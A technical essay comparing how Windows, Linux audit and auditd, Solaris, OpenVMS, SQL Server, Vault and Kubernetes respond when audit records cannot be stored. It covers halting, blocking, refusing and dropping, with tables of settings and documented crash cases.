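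The page's security advice is less consistent. It warns that evidence may be missing after an incident and that an attacker may generate enough records to force a shutdown, and it proposes enabling the setting as the countermeasure to both. Enabling it helps with the first danger but creates the second, because a full log does not shut down a machine when CrashOnAuditFail is off. The page itself says further down that the setting can turn a repudiation threat, in which someone denies having done something, into a denial-of-service threat.

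Windows logs event 4906 whenever the value of CrashOnAuditFail changes, even if policy-change auditing is off. Microsoft's *4906(S): The CrashOnAuditFail value has changed* recommends an alert for every such event, which would reveal an intruder who turned the setting off. The event is less dependable when the value changes from 1 to 2, because the log that should hold it may be full. A separate machine that regularly checks whether the server responds is a better way to detect a halt.

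Microsoft's *4621(S): Administrator recovered system from CrashOnAuditFail* says that Windows logs event 4621 after the restart, and recommends an alert for this event as well. On a machine where CrashOnAuditFail should be off, the event also shows that someone has changed the settings. The event includes the warning "Some auditable activity might not have been recorded." But its only figure is the value of CrashOnAuditFail, so an investigator cannot tell from it whether one record is missing or thousands.

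## Linux audit: separate failure settings in the kernel and the recording daemon

Linux has separate audit failure settings in the kernel and in auditd, whereas on Windows a single value controls whether an audit failure halts the machine. An administrator who wants a Linux machine to halt rather than lose a record has to configure both the kernel and auditd. Even then, Linux can lose records in ways that neither configuration covers.

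### The kernel's settings

The administrator chooses the kernel's failure mode, its response to a lost record, with the -f option of auditctl:

| Mode | What the kernel does after losing a record |
|---|---|
| 0, silent | Carries on |
| 1, print (the default) | Puts a message in the system log and carries on |
| 2, panic | Stops the whole machine |

The manual page *auditctl(8)* gives four examples of failures that these modes cover: a full backlog, a lack of memory, too many records a second, and errors sending records to auditd. It suggests mode 2 for secure environments.

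A panic is the kernel's emergency stop and ends every program at once. Faith's code has no equivalent of the value 2 that keeps ordinary users out of Windows after a halt, so if a Linux machine restarts automatically after a panic, ordinary users can log on again straight away.

Two settings, backlog_limit and backlog_wait_time, also help determine how soon the kernel gives up on a record. The first is the maximum number of records a queue may hold, with 0 meaning no limit. The second is how long a program waits for space in the queue. The default is 60 seconds, and 0 means no waiting. The kernel rejects any value above ten minutes, so an administrator cannot make programs wait forever.

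The third, rate_limit, caps the number of records a second and is off by default. According to a comment in the code, the cap prevents denial-of-service attacks but causes the kernel to drop records. In mode 2, the cap instead makes such an attack possible, because the kernel counts any record above the cap as lost and panics. With a cap of 100 records a second, a user could stop the machine with a short burst of activity that the queue could easily have held.

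An administrator can reset the lost counter to zero, even when the other audit settings are locked until the next reboot. The kernel then writes the old total to the audit trail, so an investigator who finds a low count should also look for a record of a reset.

### What happens when the queue is full

When a program takes an auditable action and the main queue is full, the kernel goes through these steps:

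1. It wakes kauditd, which empties the queue, and puts the program to sleep.
2. When kauditd has been through its queues, it wakes the waiting programs. If the main queue is still too long, the program sleeps again for whatever remains of its 60 seconds.
3. If the time runs out, the kernel gives up on the record and adds one to the lost counter.
4. It applies the failure mode. In modes 0 and 1, the program continues as if nothing had gone wrong.

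Kernel code sometimes cannot sleep, for example while it is handling a hardware interrupt. In that case the kernel skips the wait and loses the record immediately.

The kernel writes a system call's record only when the call ends, so both the wait and the panic come too late to prevent the action. Red Hat's *System panics with "Kernel panic"* describes a machine that panicked at the exit from a system call made by chown, a program that changes a file's owner.

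The manual pages describe modes 0 and 1 slightly inaccurately. According to ManKier's *audit_set_failure*, the kernel reports nothing in mode 0, but in Faith's code it still prints the backlog length and the number of lost records, and omits only the line that gives the reason. The page also describes mode 1 as writing the audit record itself to the system log. The kernel cannot do that when the backlog is full, because it checks for space before it builds the record, so the system log shows that a record is missing but not what the program did.

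An investigator cannot find these losses by looking for gaps in the serial numbers either. The kernel assigns a record's number only after checking for space, so a record that fails the check never gets one. Records that the kernel loses later, for instance to the rate limit, already have numbers and can leave gaps.

Older kernels did not always enforce the time limit. Khlebnikov fixed a bug that made programs wait forever if auditd could not handle the backlog. When the time ran out, the program kept using the processor to check the queue instead of giving up on the record. Nesterov fixed a similar bug that occurred when a program received a signal while waiting. On a machine with a single processor, this repeated checking could stop anything else from running, and a customer reported that such a machine had hung. The current code puts waiting programs into a sleep that signals do not interrupt.

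### Main, retry and hold queues

The kernel originally had a single backlog. Its developers later split it into main, retry and hold queues, and kauditd now sends the hold queue first, then retry, then main. In a patch to this design, Paul Moore explains that the hold queue may store records for a long time to show what happened before auditd went away.

Since that patch, backlog_limit applies to each of the three queues separately, so a limit of 8,192 allows 24,576 records in total. Mirantis' *The auditd events cause 'backlog limit exceeded' messages* estimates that 8,192 records take about 70 megabytes of memory, or roughly 9 kilobytes each, so three full queues would need about 210 megabytes. The earlier examples used one kilobyte per record, which is realistic for a log file but too low for records held in the kernel's memory.

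If auditd is slow but steady, the main queue fills up and programs wait. The wait gives much less protection if auditd stays connected but stops accepting records altogether, perhaps because its disk has stalled. After failing to deliver a record for a tenth of a second, kauditd moves it to the retry queue, followed by everything else in the main queue. Programs only ever wait for space in the main queue, which now has room, so they keep producing records while the retry and hold queues fill. At 10,000 records a second, the three queues can hold about 2.5 seconds' worth. If auditd stalls for longer, the kernel starts losing records, even though each program could have waited 60 seconds.

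The next step depends on whether the machine was started with the option audit=1. With this option, the kernel counts a record as lost when the retry or hold queue overflows, and then applies the failure mode. Without it, the kernel does not use the hold queue. If kauditd fails five times to send a record from the retry queue, which takes about half a second, it discards that record and the rest of the retry queue. If auditd is not running, kauditd discards every record that reaches it. It tries to print these records to the system log, but the kernel limits how many messages it prints in a short time. Kauditd does not add to the lost counter or apply the failure mode in either case.

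A machine in failure mode 2 (panic) can lose thousands of records without panicking, and its lost counter can still read zero. An administrator who checks only the failure mode will not notice the loss.

The developers have changed their minds about whether the kernel should panic when auditd is missing. A 2008 Linux kernel patch by Eric Paris made the kernel panic only if auditd was running. Before that, machines in mode 2 had crashed when someone stopped auditd. The script that stopped it also deleted the audit rules, and each deletion produced a record. With auditd gone, the kernel tried to print these records, exceeded its own limit of ten quick messages and panicked. The patch that introduced a store for records produced while auditd is missing, *save audit_backlog_limit audit messages in case auditd comes back*, describes the store as "NOT a reliable mechanism" and one that should never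 cause a panic.

The current code no longer has that exemption. If auditd is stopped on a machine in mode 2 that started with audit=1, the kernel panics as soon as the hold queue overflows. A strict administrator would want this if an intruder had killed auditd, but it also means that a botched software update can cause an outage.

### Panics and lost records in practice

The kernel starts making programs wait only when a queue exceeds its limit, so the queue is one record over the limit in the crash reports. In Red Hat's chown case, it held 8,193 records against a limit of 8,192. Red Hat's *VMcore analysis on "Kernel panic"* gives the same figures for a machine running telegraf, which collects performance data. Red Hat's *System crashed with the message "Kernel panic"* describes a machine with a larger limit that still panicked in April 2012, while running the file search program find, with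 16,385 records against a limit of 16,384.

| Program running at the panic | Records in the queue | Limit | Lost counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| chown | 8,193 | 8,192 | 57 |
| telegraf | 8,193 | 8,192 | 1 |
| find | 16,385 | 16,384 | 1 |

Two of the machines stopped at the first lost record, as they should in mode 2. The machine running chown had already lost 56 records without panicking. It may have lost them before the administrator's settings took effect, or while auditd was not running, when kernels of that period did not panic. Each of the three programs produced the record that did not fit, but did not necessarily cause the overload.

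Red Hat also describes a panic on a newer kernel with separate queues. The message was "kauditd retry queue overflow", and the running process was kauditd, not a user's program. Just before the panic, the kernel printed the record it could not keep. The decoded record shows someone using chmod to change the permissions on a series of log files, which is ordinary maintenance.

Bosch (2018) asked the Linux audit mailing list for help with an Ubuntu server that ran containers. He had installed a package of security settings that included mode 2 and a limit of 8,192, and the server soon began to panic and reboot. He switched to mode 0 and raised the limit to 524,288, but the lost counter still showed 52. His status report shows a backlog_wait_time of 0, so programs on the server did not wait for space in the queue. By Mirantis' estimate, a full queue at the new limit would use about 4.4 gigabytes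 of memory.

Machines that do not panic can lose far more records. Mirantis's instructions for dealing with a full backlog show a lost counter of 1,351,280. A sample message in Red Hat's *auditd reports "Error receiving audit netlink packet (No buffer space available)"* shows 126,533,574 lost records on a machine with a limit of 65,536. At 4,000 lost records a second, the rate in the earlier overload example, it would have taken almost nine hours to reach that number. Neither page gives the period covered by its counter, so the figures do not show what share of records was lost.

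Red Hat describes a separate fault in which auditd repeatedly reports that it has no buffer space, but the kernel never logs "backlog limit exceeded". The fault appears after auditd rotates its log files or when an administrator installs a large software update. The connection that carries records from kauditd to auditd has its own buffer, which can fill while the kernel's queues still have room, and backlog_limit does not control its size. Red Hat lists automatic panics in mode 2 among the symptoms.

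Netdata's *Linux Audit Subsystem* describes two monitoring alerts, one for lost records and one for a backlog that is filling up on a machine in mode 2. Both rely on the kernel's own figures, so they do not detect records that kauditd discards without counting or records that auditd accepts but fails to store.

### What auditd does about a full or faulty disk

auditd watches the free space on the disk that holds its log and can respond at three points. It also has a separate setting for errors:

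| Setting | When auditd applies it |
|---|---|
| space_left_action | Free space falls below a first threshold |
| admin_space_left_action | Free space falls below a second, lower threshold |
| disk_full_action | No space is left |
| disk_error_action | auditd detects an error while writing a record or rotating log files |

The administrator chooses an action for each from nearly the same list. Arch Linux's manual page defines them as follows:

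- ignore does nothing, except that auditd still puts a message in the system log if the disk is full.
- syslog puts a warning in the system log.
- email also sends the warning to an administrator, but is available only for the two thresholds.
- rotate deletes the oldest log files to make space, and is not available for disk errors.
- exec runs a script that the administrator has written.
- suspend stops writing records but leaves auditd running.
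- single switches to single-user mode, in which people can use the machine only from its own console.
- halt shuts the machine down.

Once the disk is full, the ignore, syslog and suspend settings all effectively drop new records, and rotate is a form of overwriting. A script can do almost anything, such as divert records to another disk. Single-user mode locks out ordinary users but, unlike halt, lets an administrator at the console clear the disk without restarting.

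The developers have removed the halt option for the first threshold. According to Arch Linux's manual, an administrator has no chance to free space if the machine shuts down at the first warning. Halt is still available for the second threshold, for a full disk and for disk errors.

The usual defaults keep the machine running. A bug report to Red Hat about auditd 2.0.6 shows suspend as the original setting for reaching the second threshold, for a full disk and for disk errors. OpenDev's *V 38468*, a note on securing OpenStack servers, also gives suspend as the default for a full disk. It warns that under this setting the machine stops keeping track of what programs do, and it changes the setting to syslog so that a remote log server can alert an administrator. Someone is then more likely to notice the full disk, but auditd still cannot save the records.

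auditd may also not repeat its warnings, because it carries out the action for each of the two thresholds only once, unless that action is rotate. In *space_left_action* (Grubb, 2009), an administrator filled a disk, freed space and filled it again, and received a warning only the first time. Grubb answered that the administrator should tell auditd to resume after freeing space. An administrator who forgets to do this may get no warning the next time the disk fills.

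Arch Linux's manual recommends much stricter settings for sites where the system must deny access if it cannot keep an audit trail. The log gets its own disk partition, so no other program can use up the space, and auditd keeps every old log file. As free space runs low, auditd sends an email at the first threshold and puts the system in single-user mode at the second. When the disk is full, it either switches the system to single-user mode or halts it.

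For disk errors, however, the manual allows these sites to choose syslog, depending on their policy for hardware faults. With that setting, a system that stops when its disk is full will keep running after a disk error. Auditd stops reporting the errors after five warnings in a row.

### When a record is safe

Once auditd accepts a record, kauditd deletes its own copy. After that, whether the record survives depends on auditd's flush setting.

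By default (incremental_async), auditd flushes records to disk in the background, in batches whose size the freq option sets. The incremental option flushes the same way but not in the background, and none leaves the timing to the operating system. The data option keeps the log file's contents up to date on disk at all times, and sync also keeps the file's metadata, such as its size, up to date.

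If freq is 50, a power cut can destroy about 50 records that auditd had already written to the log file, and more if the background flush has fallen behind. Mode 2 halts the machine with a kernel panic before auditd can flush anything, so it can destroy these records as well as those in the kernel's queues. Arch Linux's manual recommends data or sync for the strict sites, but auditd then has to wait for the disk more often, so less activity is enough to fill the backlog.

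The flush setting also affects when auditd discovers a disk fault. openEuler's *In auditd check if log file is valid before closing* modifies code in which a failed flush in incremental mode triggers disk_error_action. By then auditd may have written a whole batch of records that never reached the disk, and even if the action is halt, the machine stops only after those records are lost.

### A machine set to panic can still lose records to a full disk

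Grubb explained in a 2013 answer that the failure mode covers only the kernel. A machine in mode 2 does not panic when the disk is full as long as auditd keeps accepting records, because the kernel cannot detect that auditd failed to save them.

The bug report to Red Hat shows this happening. The tester set auditd's disk actions to syslog and filled the disk. auditd took a record from the kernel, tried to write it and reported "Record was not written to disk". The kernel had already passed the record on, so it did not count the record as lost, and mode 2 would not have stopped the machine.

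The effect of auditd suspending logging is harder to establish. If auditd stopped taking records from the kernel, the queues would overflow, and a machine in mode 2 that started with audit=1 would panic. If it continues to take records but discards them, the machine keeps running and the lost counter does not change.

A suspended auditd probably keeps taking records from the kernel without writing them to disk. The manual describes it as still alive but no longer writing to the disk. In *Logging not resumed after low disk space*, Bigonville (2014) describes a machine that had run out of space the day before. He noticed the problem only because the log had no new entries, and he did not mention slow programs or warnings of a full backlog. If auditd had stopped taking records for a whole day, he would probably have seen both, unless the machine produced very few records.

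The manual, however, warns that records build up in the kernel while auditd runs a script. The openEuler patch shows that auditd marks logging as suspended in that case too, so if the warning is accurate, records might also build up during an ordinary suspension.

An administrator can test whether a particular version of auditd discards records after it suspends logging. The test machine should start with audit=1, use mode 1 and suspend logging when the disk is full. The administrator fills the disk, produces more records than the three queues can hold and checks the lost counter. If the counter has not increased, auditd is discarding the records, and mode 2 would not protect the machine.

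Auditd may not resume logging after the problem that made it suspend logging is fixed. Moriwaka (2007), in *Auditd does not recover from logging_suspended state*, filled a disk with a junk file until auditd suspended logging, then deleted the file, but logging did not resume. Bigonville had to restart auditd in 2014, and Red Hat's *Why does auditd not resume logging after space is made available* describes the same problem on Red Hat Enterprise Linux 6.

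A later change makes automatic recovery even less likely. Auditd now closes the log file when it suspends logging. A comment in openEuler's *In auditd close the logging file descriptor when log* says this lets an administrator move or delete the file without auditd continuing to write to a deleted one. But auditd measures free space through the open log file, and openEuler's other patch makes it skip the measurement when the file is closed. It can't detect when space is available again, so someone has to tell it to resume.

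Other programs have had trouble detecting when auditd suspends logging. In *how to tell if auditd has suspended logging*, 2rs2ts asked how a monitoring program could detect this, and another user who read the code of version 2.6.7 found no way to query auditd directly. The suggested workaround was to send a test record and check whether it appeared in the log, which is still a good check because it tests the whole path from the kernel to the log file. Detection is easier in newer versions, since the code in CentOS's *auditd event* includes a status report that shows whether logging is suspended.

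A program that writes its own audit records has the same problem. Kenan Avdic, a developer, told the mailing list that the function his software used to send records reported success even when auditd was not running. His software therefore could not detect a failed record and refuse the action it described.

### A link that the developers considered

In 2004, the developers discussed having auditd notify the kernel when the disk was full. Mounir Bsaibes's plan, quoted in *handling disk full* (Smalley, 2004), was for auditd to send a message called AUDIT_SUSPEND. The kernel would then put each program to sleep when it reached an auditable action and wake it once there was space.

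The plan was a response to the Controlled Access Protection Profile, the Common Criteria profile that replaced class C2. A participant in *handling disk full* summarised the profile as not allowing certain actions to finish if the system could not audit them. Another asked whether "can't be audited" meant that a record had failed to reach auditd or had failed to reach the disk. The kernel's failure mode covers only records that fail to reach auditd, and the proposed message would have also covered those that fail to reach the disk.

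Putting programs to sleep could cause deadlock, because the kernel would also put to sleep the program an administrator was using to clear the disk. The participant who raised this objection in *Handling disk full & No Kernel resources* suggested reserving enough disk space in advance to record the clean-up, and sending the message while that space was still free.

The current kernel does not accept this kind of message. Part of the idea remains in auditd's second threshold, which reserves space for administrators' records and can switch the machine to single-user mode before the disk is full. But auditd enforces that rule by itself, and only if the administrator has changed the default.

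Linux comes closest to halting on every lost record when an administrator starts the machine with audit=1, chooses mode 2 and leaves the rate limit off. The administrator must also configure auditd to keep old log files, use the data or sync flush setting, and either switch to single-user mode or halt the machine if the disk fills up or has an error. The table shows what the system loses under each setting.

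| Setting | Trigger | What the system loses |
|---|---|---|
| backlog_limit and backlog_wait_time | The main queue stays over its limit for the whole wait | The new record, which the kernel counts |
| Started with audit=1 | auditd stalls or disappears, and the retry or hold queue overflows | Records that no longer fit, which the kernel counts |
| Started without audit=1 | auditd stalls for about half a second, or disappears | Records waiting in the retry queue, or all new ones if auditd is gone, without a count |
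| rate_limit | Programs produce more records a second than the cap | Records above the cap, which the kernel counts |
| Failure mode 2 | The kernel counts any record as lost | That record, the kernel's queues and anything auditd has not flushed |
| flush set to none, incremental or incremental_async | Power cut, panic or disk fault | Records that have not reached the disk |
| rotate | Low space, a full disk or a log file at its size limit | The oldest records |
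| ignore or syslog | Full disk or disk error | Each record that auditd fails to write, outside the kernel's count |
| suspend | Low space, a full disk or a disk error | All new records until someone tells auditd to resume, probably outside the kernel's count |
| single or halt | Low space, a full disk or a disk error | Any record that auditd had already failed to write |

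## Refusing or delaying the action instead of halting the machine

Linux blocks a program for only a limited time before the kernel drops the program's audit record. Other systems block the program until they can write the record, or refuse the action, so that the machine can keep running without losing the record. The best-documented early example is Solaris, a version of Unix that Sun Microsystems developed and Oracle now owns.

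### Solaris: waiting for space

When all the disks for audit files were full on early versions of Solaris, the recording process sent a warning to the console and emailed the administrators. According to Oracle's *SunSHIELD Basic Security Module Guide*, it then repeatedly slept and checked for space, and the system suspended all auditable actions until someone freed space. A site that preferred losing records to suspending actions could have a script move or delete old files, or set a policy that dropped new records.

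That policy is called cnt, for "count". The manual page *auditon* (2017), from illumos, an open-source descendant of Solaris, defines cnt as an instruction not to suspend processes when audit storage is full or inaccessible. The program continues and the kernel counts the lost record. If cnt is off, the program sleeps until there is space.

By default, programs start waiting when the queue holds 100 records and resume when it has shrunk to 10. Suppose again that they produce 10,000 records a second and the recorder drains 6,000. Programs then alternate between running for 22.5 milliseconds, while the queue grows from 10 records to 100, and waiting for 15 milliseconds, while it shrinks back to 10.

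Oracle (2020) explains that the kernel blocks the thread (a single line of execution within a program) delivering the record. The action may already be over, as on Linux, but the thread can't take another auditable action until the queue accepts its record, so it is never more than one action ahead of the audit trail.

### What ahlt stops

Solaris has a second policy, ahlt, which halts the machine, but Sun's guides differ on when it does so. For Trusted Solaris 7, a high-security edition, Oracle's *Trusted Solaris Audit Administration* says that the system suspends auditable actions by default and that ahlt "is in effect". It also says that ahlt shuts a workstation down when its audit disks are full. These statements conflict, because a machine that has shut down has no actions to suspend. The version 8 edition instead says that ahlt is off by default and that it halts the computer if the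 computer cannot queue the record of an "asynchronous" event.

The illumos manual page supports the version 8 definition. It says ahlt halts the machine when the system cannot deliver a "non-attributable" record, one that does not belong to a particular process. The kernel has no process to put to sleep in that case, so it must either lose the record or stop the machine. Oracle's guide to Solaris 10 also limits ahlt to asynchronous events.

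The two policies therefore cover different records, and an administrator can combine them in four ways:

| Policies | Record that belongs to a process | Record that belongs to no process |
|---|---|---|
| cnt on, ahlt off | Drop and count | Drop and count |
| cnt off, ahlt off | Block | Drop and count |
| cnt off, ahlt on | Block | Halt |
| cnt on, ahlt on | Drop and count | Halt |

The guides that link ahlt to full disks describe an indirect effect. If ahlt is on and cnt is off, a full disk first causes the queue to fill and programs to wait. Oracle's *System Administration Guide* explains that the machine halts only when an asynchronous event occurs, and nobody can predict when that will be. An administrator can then recover the queued records from a saved crash dump, but has to follow pointers in the dump to find the record that caused the halt, because it never reached the queue.

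The guides for Trusted Solaris 7 and 8 forbade cnt in an "evaluated configuration", the set-up that security evaluators had approved. The version 7 guide said that such a system should suspend when its audit buffer overflowed. This is good evidence that a product could pass a security evaluation by blocking programs instead of halting the machine. The same guide warned that a site that chose to halt would have to deal with the full disk in single-user mode, which it called "not a secure practice".

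The default later changed from blocking to dropping. Oracle (2014) lists the Solaris 11.2 default as cnt on and ahlt off, and version 11.4 has the same default. A US defence requirement for Solaris 11 on STIG Viewer (2026) specifies the opposite, ahlt on and cnt off. FreeBSD, another version of Unix, uses the same policy names. It ships with cnt on and recommends leaving ahlt off unless the site wants a full disk to halt the system.

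On Solaris 11, neither policy takes effect while at least one output module can still accept records. Adding a second destination, such as a remote server, can therefore prevent both waiting and halting. But while one destination is down, each new record is stored in only one place.

### OpenVMS: suspending the busiest processes first

OpenVMS, an operating system for large servers, suspends processes in stages, so programs that produce few records are less likely to be delayed by the ones that filled the queue. According to HP, the audit server, which records the messages, can fall behind because of a slow device, a disk space problem or a sudden surge of messages.

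By default, the stages begin at 100, 200 and 300 waiting messages, according to VSI, which now maintains OpenVMS. At 200, the audit server suspends any process that has submitted at least two of the waiting messages. At 300, it suspends every process with a message waiting. A process that takes one auditable action a minute can therefore keep running until the last stage.

The audit server never suspends processes on an exclusion list, so those processes can still fill its memory. If they do, the server deletes the oldest messages by default. HP describes two alternatives: ignoring new messages until memory is available, or crashing the system.

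### SQL Server: failing the operation

Microsoft's database, SQL Server, offers a choice between dropping, refusing and halting. Microsoft describes three values for the setting ON_FAILURE:

- CONTINUE, the default, lets operations proceed and loses their records.
- FAIL_OPERATION makes an operation fail if it needs an audit record, but allows other operations.
- SHUTDOWN stops the database server, though not the machine it runs on.

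Another setting, QUEUE_DELAY, can weaken the two strict values. By default, SQL Server can hold records for up to a second before processing them. If the disk fails during that second, some operations have probably already finished, so it is too late to refuse them. Setting the delay to 0 makes SQL Server deliver each record synchronously, so operations have to wait for the disk.

SQL Server can also refuse operations once it has created the number of audit files set in MAX_FILES. Any action that would generate another record then fails with an error. Microsoft does not restrict this to servers that use FAIL_OPERATION. An administrator who chose CONTINUE to keep a database available, and then capped the number of files to save disk space, might not expect operations to fail.

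### Vault: no record, no answer

HashiCorp's Vault stores passwords, encryption keys and other secrets, and gives them to authorized programs. HashiCorp's *Audit devices* says that Vault does not respond to requests when it cannot record them on any of its audit devices, which are destinations for records such as files or network connections. Unlike SQL Server, Vault has no setting that lets requests continue without records, although auditing is off until an administrator enables the first device.

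Vault needs only one audit device to record a request successfully, so HashiCorp recommends having several. If one device returns an error, Vault can use another. But if a write to one device never finishes, every request hangs until that device recovers, even if the others are working. Adding a second device on the network therefore protects against a full local disk, but it also means that a blocked network write can stop Vault.

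A record can also be too large to write. HashiCorp's *Recover blocked audit devices* describes failures when a program lists a very large number of certificates, because the record exceeds the size that the system log accepts. Vault cannot record the request even though the device is working and has room. HashiCorp offers an option that replaces the contents of long lists with a count. This shrinks the record enough to store it, but an investigator can no longer see which items the program listed.

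Vault's rule depends on the operating system reporting a failed write. In *Vault file audit log availability behaviour*, a user removed all permissions from Vault's audit file and then deleted it, but Vault continued to answer requests. It created a new, empty file after a restart. The user tested three versions, the newest being 1.21.2. Vault probably kept answering because a program on Linux can keep writing to a file it has already opened, even after someone deletes the file's name. The writes succeed, but the records disappear when the program closes the file.

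### Kubernetes: "blocking" does not mean refusing

Kubernetes runs programs on clusters of machines, and administrators control it by sending requests to its API server. Kubernetes' *Auditing* describes three modes for recording these requests:

- batch stores records in memory and sends them later.
- blocking makes each response wait while the server processes the record.
- blocking-strict does the same, but also fails the request if the server cannot store the record made on arrival.

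By default, the server uses blocking mode for records it writes to a local file and batch mode for those it sends to a remote service. In batch mode, the default buffer holds 10,000 records, and the server drops any that do not fit. It sends at most 10 batches a second on average, with up to 400 records in each, or 4,000 records a second. If 10,000 new records arrived every second, the buffer would fill in about 1.7 seconds, and the server would then lose 60% of new records.

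In Kubernetes' *audit.go*, the source file for these options, blocking mode waits for the attempt to write the record and then reports success whether or not the write worked. Despite the mode's name, a full disk therefore does not stop requests.

Even blocking-strict, the strictest mode, may not refuse any requests. The file that handles requests, also called *audit.go* (2016), rejects a request only if the server cannot store the record made when the request arrives. Administrators can leave that record out to reduce the size of the log, and the code then treats it as stored. The first example policy in Kubernetes' documentation leaves it out for every request. A server that combined that policy with blocking-strict would not refuse any requests when the disk was full.

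| System | Options when it cannot store a record | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Early Solaris | Block, or drop | Block |
| Solaris 11 | Block or drop if the record belongs to a process; halt or drop if it does not | Drop and count |
| OpenVMS, messages piling up | Suspend processes in stages, except those on the exclusion list | Suspend |
| OpenVMS, audit server out of memory | Delete old messages, ignore new ones, or crash | Delete old messages |
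| SQL Server | Drop, refuse, or stop the database server | Drop |
| Vault, with auditing enabled | Refuse if every device returns an error; block if any device hangs | The same |
| Kubernetes, local file | Drop, wait for the write but ignore errors, or refuse | Wait but ignore errors |
| Kubernetes, remote service | The same as for a local file | Buffer, then drop |

### Recording before or after the action

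A system that refuses unrecorded actions has to decide whether to write the record before or after the action. Suppose a program is about to delete a payroll file. If the system writes "deleted the payroll file" first and crashes before the deletion, the trail describes a deletion that never happened. If it deletes the file first and crashes before writing the record, the trail contains nothing about the deletion.

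To refuse an action it cannot log, a system must write the record before acting, when it does not yet know whether the action will succeed. It can truthfully record only that, for example, a program is about to delete a file. The system therefore needs an *intent record* before the action and an *outcome record* afterwards, with a shared identifier so that an investigator can match them. Kubernetes' *package audit* (2017) describes such a pair in version 1.4. The first entry contains the user, the kind of request and its target, and the second contains the response code. Vault also records each request and response separately.

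With two records, a crash can leave the trail in one of these states:

| When the system crashes | What the trail contains | Did the program delete the file? |
|---|---|---|
| Before the intent record | Nothing | No |
| After the intent record but before the deletion | Intent only | No |
| After the deletion but before the outcome record | Intent only | Yes |
| After the outcome record | Intent and outcome | Yes |

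An intent record without an outcome doesn't show whether the deletion happened, because the system could have crashed just before it or just after. A third record would not help, since the system could also crash between the deletion and that record.

Writing both an intent record and an outcome record does make the problem much smaller. If the system always waits for the intent record to reach the disk before it acts, an action with no intent record did not happen. A system that acts while the intent record is still in memory can lose both records in the same crash. With the wait, the only doubtful actions are those in progress when the system crashed. If a server handles 1,000 requests a second and each takes 20 milliseconds, about 20 are in progress at any moment, so a crash leaves roughly 20 for an investigator to check. If the server wrote only outcome records, the investigator would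 have no list of what to check.

Some of these checks are easy. If the payroll file still exists and nobody has restored it, the deletion did not happen. But reading a file may leave it unchanged, so nobody can tell from an intent record alone whether the program read it. A database can avoid this uncertainty for its own data by saving a change and the record of it in a single transaction, which takes effect completely or not at all. That does not work for actions outside the database, such as sending an email or many of the things an AI agent does.

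The second write can also fail without a crash, for example because the intent record used the last of the disk space. By then it is too late to refuse the action. The Kubernetes code ignores this failure and completes the request normally, even in blocking-strict mode. Vault instead withholds its response. According to HashiCorp's *Filtering audit entries*, Vault's security model requires both the request and the response to be recorded successfully before a client receives any secret material.

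Vault's approach works well for secrets, because a password that never leaves Vault has not leaked. It works less well for requests that change something. HashiCorp's sample error messages include one for a certificate request whose response Vault could not record. Vault may already have created the certificate by then, although the client never received it. If the client assumes that nothing happened and tries again, Vault may create a second one.

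### Letting someone fix the problem

A system that refuses or blocks every auditable action also stops an administrator trying to clear the disk, unless it reserves space for the administrator's records, as auditd can. But a 10-megabyte reserve holds only about 10,000 one-kilobyte records, so an administrator deleting 20,000 old files, with a record for each, would use it up halfway through. A reserve also does not help if the disk is faulty or the recorder has crashed.

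SQL Server exempts the administrator instead. After an audit failure shuts down the server, an administrator can restart it in single-user mode. Any audit set to SHUTDOWN then behaves as if set to CONTINUE for that session, according to Microsoft's *SQL Server Audit (Database Engine)*. The administrator can make repairs, but SQL Server might not record them. It does write a message to its error log showing that someone bypassed the rule, so an investigator can identify the session.

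Single-user mode accepts only one connection, so the exemption applies to whoever connects first. Microsoft's *SQL 2012 Security Audit 3 (Predicate and Failure)* warns that on a busy server another user or program often connects before the administrator. Its solution is to start the server so that it accepts a connection only from a named tool. This stops ordinary applications from taking the connection by accident, but it is mainly a convenience because a program can claim to be that tool.

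A refusal rule can prevent an administrator from turning it off. A fault in SQL Server 2012 disconnected users whose operations triggered certain audits set to FAIL_OPERATION. Microsoft suggested changing the setting or removing the audit's filter, but warned that disabling the audit might also fail. Changing an audit can itself be an audited action, so the faulty audit could block its own removal. In that case, the administrator had to restart the server with a minimal configuration.

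Similarly, a Vault administrator cannot fix a blocked device by adding another one, because Vault will not complete that request either. HashiCorp tells administrators to free or add disk space through the operating system, or to restore the network connection. The operating system can record this work in its own audit trail, so the repair need not go unrecorded. But if both trails are on the same full disk, the operating system must also halt, refuse the action or drop the record.

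Vault also exempts a few requests from auditing, including health checks and the requests to seal and unseal it, which lock and unlock its store of secrets. An administrator can therefore lock Vault in an emergency even if no audit device works. However, these requests never appear in the audit trail, even when the audit devices are working. OpenBao's *Audit devices*, the documentation for an open-source version of Vault, has a shorter list. It still includes sealing and unsealing, but not the request that makes the active server hand over to another one.

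Exemptions can also last longer than intended. OpenVMS does not remove a process from its exclusion list when the process logs out, so an administrator who exempts a repair session has to remove it by hand. An exemption that ends with the session, as in SQL Server, is safer. Exemptions should also be hard to obtain unnoticed, because an intruder with an administrator's password could fill the disk and then use the exemption to act without leaving records.

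## Dropping records: how much is lost, and who can cause it

Linux, SQL Server and Solaris 11 drop records by default if the recorder falls behind for long enough. How much this matters depends on how many records are lost and whether an intruder can cause the loss on purpose.

### What counters and gaps can prove

If the lost-record counter is at 57, the missing records could cover 57 harmless file reads or an entire break-in, and on Linux the true number may be higher. The final total also doesn't show when records were lost, so the counter is more useful if another machine reads it regularly. Suppose a monitoring program saves the value every minute, and it rises by 5,000 between 02:10 and 02:11 but stays the same for the rest of the night. An investigator then knows to distrust that minute and, if the counter included every lost record, can still rely on the trail for the rest of the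 night.

Sequence numbers can show where records are missing from an audit trail. Bansal and colleagues print a sample Linux record numbered 5,893,333. If the next record were number 5,893,340, six would be missing, and the timestamps on either side would show roughly when they were lost. This works only if the system numbers records before it can lose them, but Linux drops records without numbering them when its queue is full.

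Sequence numbers also cannot show whether records are missing from the end of the trail. If the trail stops at 5,893,333, the machine may have had nothing more to record, the recorder may have failed, or someone may have deleted later records. One remedy is to have the recorder write a marker every minute, so that any longer gap is suspicious.

Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues (2025) explain in *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* how an intruder can cut off the end of an audit trail undetected, even when the system signs its records. Some logging systems compute a tag for each record, a short code that depends on the record and a secret key. If the system stores the tags unencrypted, an intruder who controls the machine can delete the newest records and put back an older tag that matches the shortened trail. Their own system, Nitro, keeps one running tag for all the records so far, encrypts any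 copies it saves and changes the key after every record. An intruder who takes over the machine finds only the latest tag, which does not match a shortened trail.

This check fails whenever a signed record is missing, so it cannot distinguish deletion from overload. It also does not detect records that the system dropped before signing them.

### Why bursts are worse than the average suggests

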